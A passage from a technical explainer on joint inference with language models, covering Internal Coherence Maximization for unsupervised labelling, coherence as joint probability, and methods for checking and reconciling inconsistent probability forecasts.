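2. *Relabel.* It picks another example, which may already have a label, so that early mistakes can still change. Unlabelled examples that share a constraint with labelled ones are about 100 times more likely to come up. The model sees all the other labelled examples and gives this one its most probable label.

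3. *Repair contradictions.* If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program tries every permitted combination for the two examples and adopts the best if it raises the score. It does this before judging the new label. Otherwise a correct label that contradicted several wrong ones would lose to them.

4. *Accept or reject.* The program compares the score with its value before step 2. If the score rose, the change stays. If it fell by some amount $d$, the change stays with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls slowly. The program then returns to step 2.

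The last step explains why $\alpha$ needs tuning. Every new label adds a negative term to the sum, so the score falls unless the new example makes the others easier to predict. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the other probabilities don't change. With $\alpha$ at 50, the score falls by 5.3. The program would keep the label 59% of the time at the start, but only 5% of the time after 100 steps, when the temperature is about 1.8. With $\alpha$ at 20, it would still keep the label 31% of the time at that point. Wen and colleagues report that a large $\alpha$ usually gives better labels but can make the search reject too many of them, in which case they lower it to 20 or 30. They choose the value based on the search's speed, without looking at any true labels.

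All the labelled examples have to fit into the model's input at once, which limits the method to about 160 examples for replies to users. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's research blog, lists long inputs as one of the method's two main limitations. For larger data sets, the paper describes a variant that replaces few-shot prompting with *fine-tuning* (training the model further on the labelled examples). It divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. Where labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to match. This takes much less compute, but a single overconfident error can then determine the labels of every example linked to it.

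### Results

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama base models on the labels that ICM produced and compared them with copies trained on other labels, on three tasks. The model judges whether solutions to GSM8K problems are correct, judges answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies from the Alpaca dataset. The reference labels are golden labels for the first two tasks and ordinary human annotations for Alpaca.

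| Task | Model | Training examples | Test examples | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,560 | 2,971 | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 2,560 | 1,000 | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 2,048 | 933 | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

Before any training, the same models scored 48%, 60% and 50% on these tasks, which is about chance on the first and third. ICM brought them within about one point of the accuracy reached by training on golden labels. It also did better than training on labels from GPT-4o, a larger model already trained on human feedback. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier unsupervised method described in a later section, reached 67%, 63% and 53%.

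Each Alpaca training example had a label from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat noisy individual judgments, which is easier than beating golden labels. The TruthfulQA figure may be too high because of a leak in the constraints, which the section on testing covers.

On the blog posts, ICM labels led to 79.7% accuracy, golden labels to 80.5% and GPT-4o's labels to 77.0%. The five human annotators were right about only 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as training examples, so the model could learn almost nothing from their labels.

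Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also replicated the findings on a different base model with separate code.

They also used ICM to train an assistant. Developers usually train a *reward model* on human judgments of which replies are better, then use its scores to train the assistant. In the 2025 version, ICM labelled about 6,000 comparisons between replies. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 comparisons, and trained a second one on the full set. A Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with the second reward model beat an assistant trained with human labels 60% of the time. In the January 2026 revision, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without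 human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. In both versions another reward model judged the replies, so the results don't show which assistant people would prefer.

The revision also suggests that human labels remain useful for stronger models. In reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, ICM's labels slightly beat human ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM can only bring out what the base model has already learned, and here the human labels seem to have added something beyond that. Human labels are expensive, though, and 5,000 ICM labels did better than 512 human ones for both models.

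Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested ICM on moral judgments with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They measured accuracy as agreement with the people who labelled the data. On questions of everyday morality, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% and that of a Mistral model from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, the two models improved less, from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60% respectively.

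Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut the error rate from 12% to 4% on statements that various groups have human rights. This is weaker evidence, because the benchmark checks whether the model affirms each right, so a method that drifted towards labelling everything "true" would do well on it.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wen and colleagues tested three possible weaknesses. The first was that the search might depend on starting with good labels. With Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, they started the search with eight golden labels, eight random ones or eight wrong ones. Random labels did about as well as golden ones on average, but results varied slightly more between runs. Wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately, and the search corrected many of them. Labelling *every* example at the start worked badly, whether the labels were random or the model's own first guesses, because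 the search often stayed close to those initial labels.

Removing the logical constraints hurt performance only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on everything. The paper concludes that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's performance and that the constraints mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

They also tested whether the models simply tolerate bad labels, in which case any labels with the same share of errors would work equally well. The researchers added random errors to golden labels until their accuracy matched ICM's, then used each set as examples in the model's input. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If that is right, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern that fits this understanding. This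 makes them less confusing as examples but harder for joint inference to remove, since it is best at removing scattered errors.

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the method's components more thoroughly. They used them to build methods that needed less compute and left out the direct search for mutual predictability, then ran these on the same data sets. They measured how much of the gap between a model's score without examples and its score with golden labels each method closed. If a model scores 50% without examples and 70% with golden labels, a method that reaches 65% has closed 75% of the gap.

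The simplest method puts two examples with random labels in the model's input. On Alpaca, even one randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with golden examples. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model the kind of task and the form of the answer. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and 68% with golden ones, so the content of the labels mattered there.

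*Bootstrapping* improves the labels in rounds. The model first labels some examples without help. The program then puts a random selection of these, half labelled "true" and half "false", into the input when the model labels a new batch, and repeats the process. Shrivastava and colleagues found that two rounds were enough. In the best simple method, the program also enforces consistency after each round. For a mathematics problem, it finds the solution with the highest score, marks it and any others with the same final answer as correct, and marks the rest as wrong. If the model gives none of the solutions a better than even chance of being correct, the program marks them all as wrong.

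| Method | Share of the gap closed, few-shot prompting | Share of the gap closed, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Given these figures, a direct search for mutual predictability can add little. The study shows that ICM's slow search isn't needed to benefit from mutual predictability on these tasks. It doesn't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant, because bootstrapping uses it indirectly when the model chooses each new label to fit the labels it can see. In the online discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, another person replicating the work also reported that consistency was a much larger factor.

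Gadetsky and colleagues had already shown that bootstrapping can work without logical constraints. On 13 language tasks, it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 60.1% to 79.3%, compared with 82.6% when the examples had true labels. The gap was wider on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, where bootstrapping reached 59.0% and true labels reached 72.3%. The method requires a model that learns well from examples in its input, since otherwise better labels don't help.

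Their largest gain, 39 points on GSM8K, came from a Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 10 points on the same problems. Wen and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models had seen benchmark data during training, to the point that even random rewards improve their scores, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much the method helps.

Part of ICM's apparent gain also came from a space at the end of the prompts in the original experiments, after which Llama models tend to produce numbers instead of words. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, the results improved a little without examples and more with random labels. On the blog posts, their model scored about 75% before seeing any examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper, although they were not sure that the space was the reason. This left only about three points between the untrained model and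 the result with golden labels.

### Computing cost

To score one proposed label, ICM runs the model once for every example already labelled, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs, and labelling 2,560 in a single search would take at least 3.3 million. The real numbers are higher, because Wen and colleagues averaged between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per label.

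Shrivastava and colleagues report that ICM took hours to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B on four of Nvidia's H200 chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same data in about 40 minutes when the final round used 128 examples in the input, and in a few minutes when it used up to 32. They also had trouble reproducing ICM's accuracy, which the section on testing discusses. For a new project, bootstrapping with enforced consistency is the sensible first choice, and ICM is worth trying if it falls short.

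### Where the match with golden labels ends

These comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 30,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points with golden labels. It rose less with the unsupervised methods, and in most cases either did not rise or fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance, instead of letting the model produce new ones during training, prevented the fall but did not improve on the results from the small data set.

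A likely explanation is that with 2,000 labels the model mostly learns which of its existing abilities to use, while with 30,000 it learns something new. Its own labels can help it use abilities it already has, but they do little to teach it new ones. The researchers did not run ICM at the larger size, so it is unknown whether ICM has the same limit.

The data sets were also unusually favourable. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false labels, every example had a definite answer, and no other property of the examples stood out more than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that prompting methods of this kind do worse when another feature is more salient than the truth. A later section covers that problem and tasks that ICM can't do at all, such as guessing a private preference for poems about the sun.

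### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the *coherence* of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. The model answers the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in view:

$$\chi(y)=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(y_n\mid x_n,\;(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1})\big)$$

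The most coherent set of labels is therefore the one with the highest joint probability under the model. The theory assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of a language model.

In their example, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it on either, and are split equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, with 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, although more people (35%) use mustard on burgers. Like the example of the three suspects, this shows that the most probable assignment need not get the most answers right. Someone guessing a stranger's tastes would get each question right 30% of the time by guessing mayonnaise for both foods, and 35% of the time by guessing mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

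Mutual predictability predicts each label from *all* the others, while coherence uses only the earlier ones. Pseudolikelihood, a training method for relational models, uses the same shortcut to avoid computing the full joint probability. The sauce example shows how the two scores can differ. If we know that a person puts mayonnaise on burgers, we can predict with certainty that they put it on fries, and vice versa, so the pair has a perfect mutual predictability of 0. This holds even if only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both and the other four combinations share the remaining 99%.

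| Answers | Joint probability | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 0.01 | −6.6 | 0 |
| Mustard and ketchup | 0.2475 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Mutual predictability still favours mayonnaise, because each answer supports the other and the formula leaves out how likely the pair was to begin with. Coherence avoids this mistake. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures are close when there are many examples and each adds little to what the rest already reveal. That probably holds for a few hundred loosely related labels, but it is less safe to assume for a small group of answers that strongly imply one another.

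Coherence can also be understood in terms of data compression. A good code gives probable messages short descriptions, with a message of probability $p$ taking about $-\log_2 p$ bits at best. The most coherent set of answers is therefore the one with the shortest description. A set of 100 true-or-false labels takes about 7 bits if the model can predict each label with probability 0.95, and 100 bits if it can only guess. Looking for coherent labels amounts to looking for a rule behind them that is simple for this model.

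### Searching by Gibbs sampling

To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, redrawing one answer at a time with all the other current answers in the model's input. A larger setting of $\beta$ makes each draw favor the more probable answers more strongly. In the long run, each set of answers appears with a frequency proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(y)}$, so a large $\beta$ concentrates the search on the most coherent sets. The program may take a long time to reach these frequencies, and a high $\beta$ can leave it stuck. In this framework, bootstrapping is an approximation that works when $\beta$ is close to 1, and a debate between two copies of a model is the case with only two questions.

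Unlike ICM, the method can handle free-form answers. Qiu and colleagues tried it on GSM8K with an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In each round they kept a random quarter of the answers to 100 problems and redrew the rest. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy on those problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but picking that round requires the true answers. On 200 separate problems, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. Early attempts were unstable and sometimes collapsed, so they made half of the draws from the model's original context.

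A second experiment compared joint scores with local ones, which rate each solution on its own. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones for groups of about five related mathematics problems. A very small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. The wrong solutions received higher local scores. But the honest solutions gained more probability from appearing together, and this gain distinguished honest solutions from wrong ones better than the local scores did. GPT-5 was directly instructed to deceive when it wrote the wrong solutions, and a model's unintentional errors might fit together better.

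Answers can also converge on something other than truth. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds on 12 science questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until Claude 3.5 Haiku described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two others gave less consistent results.

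### What Theorem 5.5 guarantees

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a slightly different problem, in which the true answers to some questions are known. The method chooses the set of answers with the best accuracy on the $N$ labelled samples, minus a penalty that grows with the length of the set's description. That length depends on a *prior*, a probability distribution $P$ over complete sets of answers. The theorem compares different priors. Write $b$ for $\log_2(1/\delta)$, which grows as the required confidence rises. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

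$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{accuracy}]-\sqrt{\frac{2b}{N}}-\sqrt{\frac{2+o(1)}{bN}}\;\big(H[Q]+\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]\big)$$

$Q$ can be any distribution over sets of answers, and $H[Q]$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The term $\mathrm{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe answers from $Q$ with a code designed for $P$. (The published formula has the opposite sign in front of $H[Q]$, but the proof gives the version above, and the conclusion doesn't change.) Only the KL term depends on the prior $P$, so if $Q$ is the process that generates the true answers, the guarantee is strongest when $P$ is as close to that process as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest prior available because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

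This is a much weaker claim than "the most coherent answers are true". The theorem identifies the prior that maximises a *lower bound* on accuracy, and a method with a smaller bound may still be more accurate in practice. The bound also concerns the worst outcomes, since it holds only when $\delta$ is so small that $b$ far exceeds the length of a typical description. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that they have not compared coherence with other ways of penalising complicated answers.

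The number of labels it takes is a further problem. A simpler bound in the paper says that, if the true answers take $L$ bits to describe, accuracy is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{4L+2\log_2 e+2b}{N}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model needs 300 bits (an invented figure) to describe the true answers. At 95% confidence, this bound stays below zero until there are about 1,200 labelled samples, more than the number of questions. The theory is therefore more useful as advice on choosing a prior than as a guarantee of accuracy.

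ICM and bootstrapping use no labelled samples, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For these methods, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. A pretrained model already contains the effect of its training data, so optimising coherence alone may be equivalent to optimising accuracy and coherence together. This requires the number of unlabelled questions to be roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant training data. With too many questions on an obscure topic, the answers would be constrained mostly by each other and very little by training.

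The method assumes that the pretrained model approximates the source of the true labels, but the model directly approximates the text that people write. The two are close for grade-school arithmetic, since most worked solutions in print are correct. They can differ widely on a subject where a popular error appears more often than the correct account, and the false answers may then have the shorter description. Qiu and colleagues don't require the truth to be the model's most likely answer to every question, but the true answers as a whole must be more coherent than a typical set of answers drawn from the model. Otherwise, they expect the search to settle on answers that are coherent but false.

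A test of one consequence of the premise used Qwen3 models of different sizes and types to score the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. When base models did the scoring, larger ones gave coherence scores that agreed better with the answering models' overall quality. This improvement with size was weakest for chat models. The result supports using base models. But quality was measured by each answering model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the reply they prefer, so the result is only indirect evidence about truth.

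## Reconciling probabilities instead of true-or-false answers

Solvers and coherence searches give each question a definite answer. For a question about the future, such as whether a candidate will win an election, a probability is more useful. Probabilities can contradict each other too, and forecasting research offers several ways to reconcile them. Forecasting is also a good test of joint inference, because the answers eventually become known, and they can't be in the training data of a model trained before the events.

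### Constraints on probabilities

Most of the constraints in this research take one of three forms.

- *Complements.* The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1.
- *Partitions.* If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.
- *Nesting.* A narrower event is no likelier than a wider one that includes it. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

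A set of forecasts is fully consistent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) and most other papers call this property "coherence", but it is not the same as the measure of that name in the previous section.

Reconciling forecasts also differs from computing marginal probabilities with the joint score. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and, when asked separately, gives its complement 0.5. The joint score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the event happens and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 if it doesn't, so the marginal probability of the event is 0.9. This calculation treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, so a forecast of 0.5 has no effect. If the forecasts were 0.9 and 0.1, which already agree, the same calculation would raise the first to 0.99. The methods in this section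 instead treat the two forecasts as estimates of the same number and leave them unchanged if they agree.

### The Brier score and the nearest consistent forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-Y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by answering 0.7, and a measure with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Even if that belief is exactly right, the expected score is 0.21, because the event is uncertain. This limits how much a good forecaster can improve their score.

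*Projection* replaces the forecasts with the set that satisfies the constraints with the smallest sum of squared changes. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 for an event and its complement add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so projection subtracts 0.2 from each, giving 0.7 and 0.3.

If the constraints are true, projection can't increase the total squared error. Let $p$ be the list of original forecasts, $q$ the projected ones and $y$ the outcomes, written as ones and zeros. Let $K$ be the set of all forecasts that satisfy the constraints. The outcomes obey the constraints, so $y$ is in $K$. For the three kinds of constraint above, $K$ is also convex, which means that a straight line between two points in $K$ stays in $K$. Expanding the square gives

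$$\|p-y\|^2=\|p-q\|^2+\|q-y\|^2+2\,(p-q)\cdot(q-y)$$

The last term can't be negative. If it were, a small step from $q$ towards $y$ would stay in $K$ and end up closer to $p$, but $q$ is already the closest point. Therefore

$$\|q-y\|^2\;\le\;\|p-y\|^2-\|p-q\|^2$$

The total error falls by at least the squared distance that the forecasts moved, whatever the outcomes are, so getting this improvement doesn't require knowing them.

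*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows more generally that, under any proper scoring rule, every inconsistent forecast has a consistent replacement that scores better in every possible outcome.

The proof for projection fails when the constraints are curved, as with the rule that the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation* (Nespoli, Biswas and Medici, 2025) shows that projection onto a curved surface still reduces the error if the surface bends away from the forecast, but may increase it otherwise.

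### How projection can harm the question that matters

The guarantee covers the sum of the errors, not each error separately. In the example, one of the two forecasts gets worse whatever happens.

| Question | Forecast | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.81 → 0.49 |
| Its complement | 0.5 → 0.3 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.25 → 0.49 |
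| Sum | | 0.26 → 0.18 | 1.06 → 0.98 |

If the event happens, the error on the original question is nine times larger than before. That is a bad result for anyone who added the second question only to check the first.

Projection splits the correction equally because it uses no information about which forecast is more reliable. It can also use unequal weights. If changes to the first forecast count three times as much as changes to the second, the result is 0.8 and 0.2, and the guarantee then applies to a weighted sum of the errors. The weights need a basis, such as the model's record on similar questions or its reasons for each forecast.

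The guarantee also no longer holds if a constraint is false. Suppose a model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, leaving 0.2 for anyone else, and someone wrongly adds the constraint that one of the two must win. Projection raises the forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4. If a third candidate wins, the total squared error on the two questions rises from 0.34 to 0.52.

### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

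Early work used the constraints to find mistakes without correcting them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted to test models on questions that people can't answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they put together 380 forecasting questions, most from an existing data set, with 1,220 variants, and counted how often GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 violated a constraint by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

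| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, also answering the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. This nearly eliminated large violations of the complement rule but did not help with the other rules. The increase in violations of Bayes' rule may be due to chance, since that check used only 51 sets of questions.

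*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) then measured different kinds of inconsistency on one scale by treating forecasts as prices. A forecaster who gives an event 0.9 and its complement 0.5 should be willing to pay $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader could sell the forecaster both tickets for $1.40 and pay out exactly $1 whether or not the event happens. Making a certain profit from inconsistent prices is called *arbitrage*.

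At fixed prices the trader could repeat this without limit, so Paleka and colleagues assume that the prices move as the trader buys and sells, following a logarithmic scoring rule. For an event with forecast $a$ whose complement has forecast $b$, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

For prices of 0.9 and 0.5, the trader moves them to 0.75 and 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.22. If the forecaster adopts the new prices, their total logarithmic score is guaranteed to improve by the same amount. This improvement corresponds to the 0.08 drop in total squared error that projection gives.

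Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight models. A forecaster failed a check if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, which happens, for example, when its probabilities for an event and its complement add up to about 1.1. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the complement check on more than half of the pairs.

More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between average arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. But errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so much of the relationship may only reflect that more capable models do better on all these measures. The correlation with the Brier score also varied widely between individual consistency checks. It was 0.92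 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions for the conditional probability rule, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the complement rule.

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. For each question, their program asked GPT-4o-mini a related question and replaced the original forecast with the one that the trader would choose. On the news questions, correcting against the complement cut the average violation of that rule from 0.036 to 0.012, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.204. Four rounds of correction reduced the violation to 0.004 and left the Brier score at 0.201. Average inconsistency over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046, because the forecasts were less consistent with those for other related questions.

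This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers a question and its complement together. The Brier score here counts only the original question. Models often handle negated questions badly, as described earlier, so the correction may have replaced good forecasts with a compromise between good and bad ones. Correcting against a reworded question, which should be about as easy as the original, improved the Brier score to 0.176.

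### Consistency in current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked in separate sessions for the probability of each of 14 events the next day. The events were ranges of returns and combinations of those ranges. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, but gave the combined range 0.82 instead of their sum, 0.78.

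Their measure is the guaranteed profit per dollar of bets at fixed prices. It covers all the events together, so it detects contradictions that separate checks could miss. The average profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only between 0.197 and 0.216. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but much more consistent models were only slightly more accurate.

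They used GPT-OSS-120B to investigate what makes forecasts inconsistent. Averaging up to five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. Irrelevant remarks in the question, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the forecasts less consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one question removed nearly all of the inconsistency. When the related questions are known in advance, this is the way to get consistent forecasts with the least compute, but it doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

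### A model that reads the reasons behind each forecast

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) presents a method that improves both consistency and accuracy. The paper starts from the weakness of projection described above. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 that a candidate wins by at least 1% and 0.50 that the candidate wins by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it wrong. We can't tell which case applies from the probabilities alone, but we might be able to from the forecaster's reasons. For example, one forecast may rest on recent polls and the other on general economic conditions.

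The method has three stages.

1. *Write related questions.* Claude Opus 4.7 writes the complement of each question, a series of narrower and wider versions and, where possible, the other members of a partition. Another use of a language model filters out invalid questions. The researchers checked 150 of the remaining groups by hand and found no errors. With the original question, a cluster contains 7.2 questions on average.

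2. *Forecast each one separately.* GPT-5.1 searches the web for news from before the question's release date. It then gives a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties.

3. *Reconcile the cluster.* A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and reasons in the cluster and produces a new probability for each question.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model to do the third stage. The training penalty has three parts with almost equal weight: the Brier score on the original questions, the size of the constraint violations, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The last part discourages unnecessary changes.

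The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions. All the training questions were settled before March 2026. The test used 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 based on data sets such as economic statistics and share prices. ForecastBench published these between May and July 2026, after the Qwen model was released. The two groups count equally in the results.

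The average Brier score over three training runs was 0.1375, compared with 0.1517 for GPT-5.1's original forecasts, a 9.3% improvement. Violations fell by 89% for complements, 90% for larger partitions and 83% for nested events. The next table compares the method with alternatives and with versions that leave out one part. Negative numbers are improvements over the original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Complement and partition violations | Nesting violations |
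|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for violations in training | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reconciler, without training | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| No reasons, only questions and forecasts | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
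| GPT-5.1 given the forecasts and constraints, but no reasons | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

Without the forecaster's reasons, the trained model still removed about 80% of the violations, but the improvement in accuracy fell from 9.32% to 2.67%, about the same as for projection. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the reasons, which contain information that the probabilities leave out.

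The related questions contributed much less to accuracy. When the trained model read ten independent runs of the same question instead, the gain was 8.88%, and the difference from the full method could easily be chance. The same is true of the slightly larger gain without the penalty for violations. The related questions and the penalty made the forecasts more consistent, but there is no clear evidence that they improved accuracy.

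Comparing the full method with an average of ten forecasts controls for the amount of computation, since the full method also runs the forecaster several times per question. The full method did better (9.32% versus 6.57%), but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), while its advantage in consistency was significant.

Simply telling a model to make its forecasts agree can make them less accurate. This happened with GPT-5.1 (last row of the table), even though its revised forecasts satisfied every constraint.

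Projection does so little for the original questions partly because it gives equal weight to the forecasts for their complements, which are worse on average. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the complements. A consistent forecaster would score the same on both, because its error on a question would equal its error on the complement. The trained model reduced the Brier score on the complements by 20%, to 0.141.

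This method is supervised because the model learns from the real outcomes of past events. Projection and Internal Coherence Maximization, by contrast, need no true answers. To use this method on questions whose answers nobody can check, someone would have to train the reconciler on other questions and rely on the skill carrying over, which Yuan and colleagues did not test.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026), another paper by Andrews, proposes training models with a penalty for inconsistency that doesn't require known outcomes. Yuan and colleagues did not try their penalty without outcomes either. When they added it to training on outcomes, accuracy did not improve.

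## How one wrong answer spreads through the constraints

A wrong answer can change correct ones through the same constraints that let several correct answers fix a wrong one. A *propagation error* is a mistake in one judgment that joint inference passes on to others. For example, an overconfident judgment that a bat is a bird led to the conclusion that a bat has feathers. How far a mistake spreads depends on the inference method, the shape of the constraint graph and, in some systems, the order of the questions.

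### Errors that inference adds

Statisticians divide a model's error into *bias*, the distance between its average prediction and the best possible one, and *variance*, how much its predictions vary around that average. Both normally come from training. In *Bias/Variance Analysis for Relational Domains*, Neville and Jensen measured how much of each comes from joint inference instead. Their models predicted each item's label under two conditions. In the first, the model was given the true labels of all the other items. In the second, it had to infer between 40% and all of those labels. Any error that appears only in the second condition comes from inference.

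As an invented example, suppose the best possible prediction for an item is 0.9, and a model predicts 0.8 on average when given the true labels and 0.6 when it has to infer them. Bias here is the squared distance between the average prediction and the best possible one, so the total bias is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Training accounts for (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 of that, and the remaining 0.08 is *inference bias*.

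*Inference variance* arises when the result depends on something arbitrary, such as random starting labels. Suppose two linked web pages, A and B, have a 0.55 and 0.45 probability of being a student's page, and the factor for their link is 0.8 if the labels match and 0.2 if they differ. Iterative classification starts by labelling A "student" and B "not student". If it relabels A first, A changes to match B, and both pages end up labelled "not student". If it relabels B first, both end up labelled "student". Either way, the program gives each label a probability of at least 0.77. The exact marginal probabilities of "student" are 0.52 and 0.48, so the evidence hardly favours either result.

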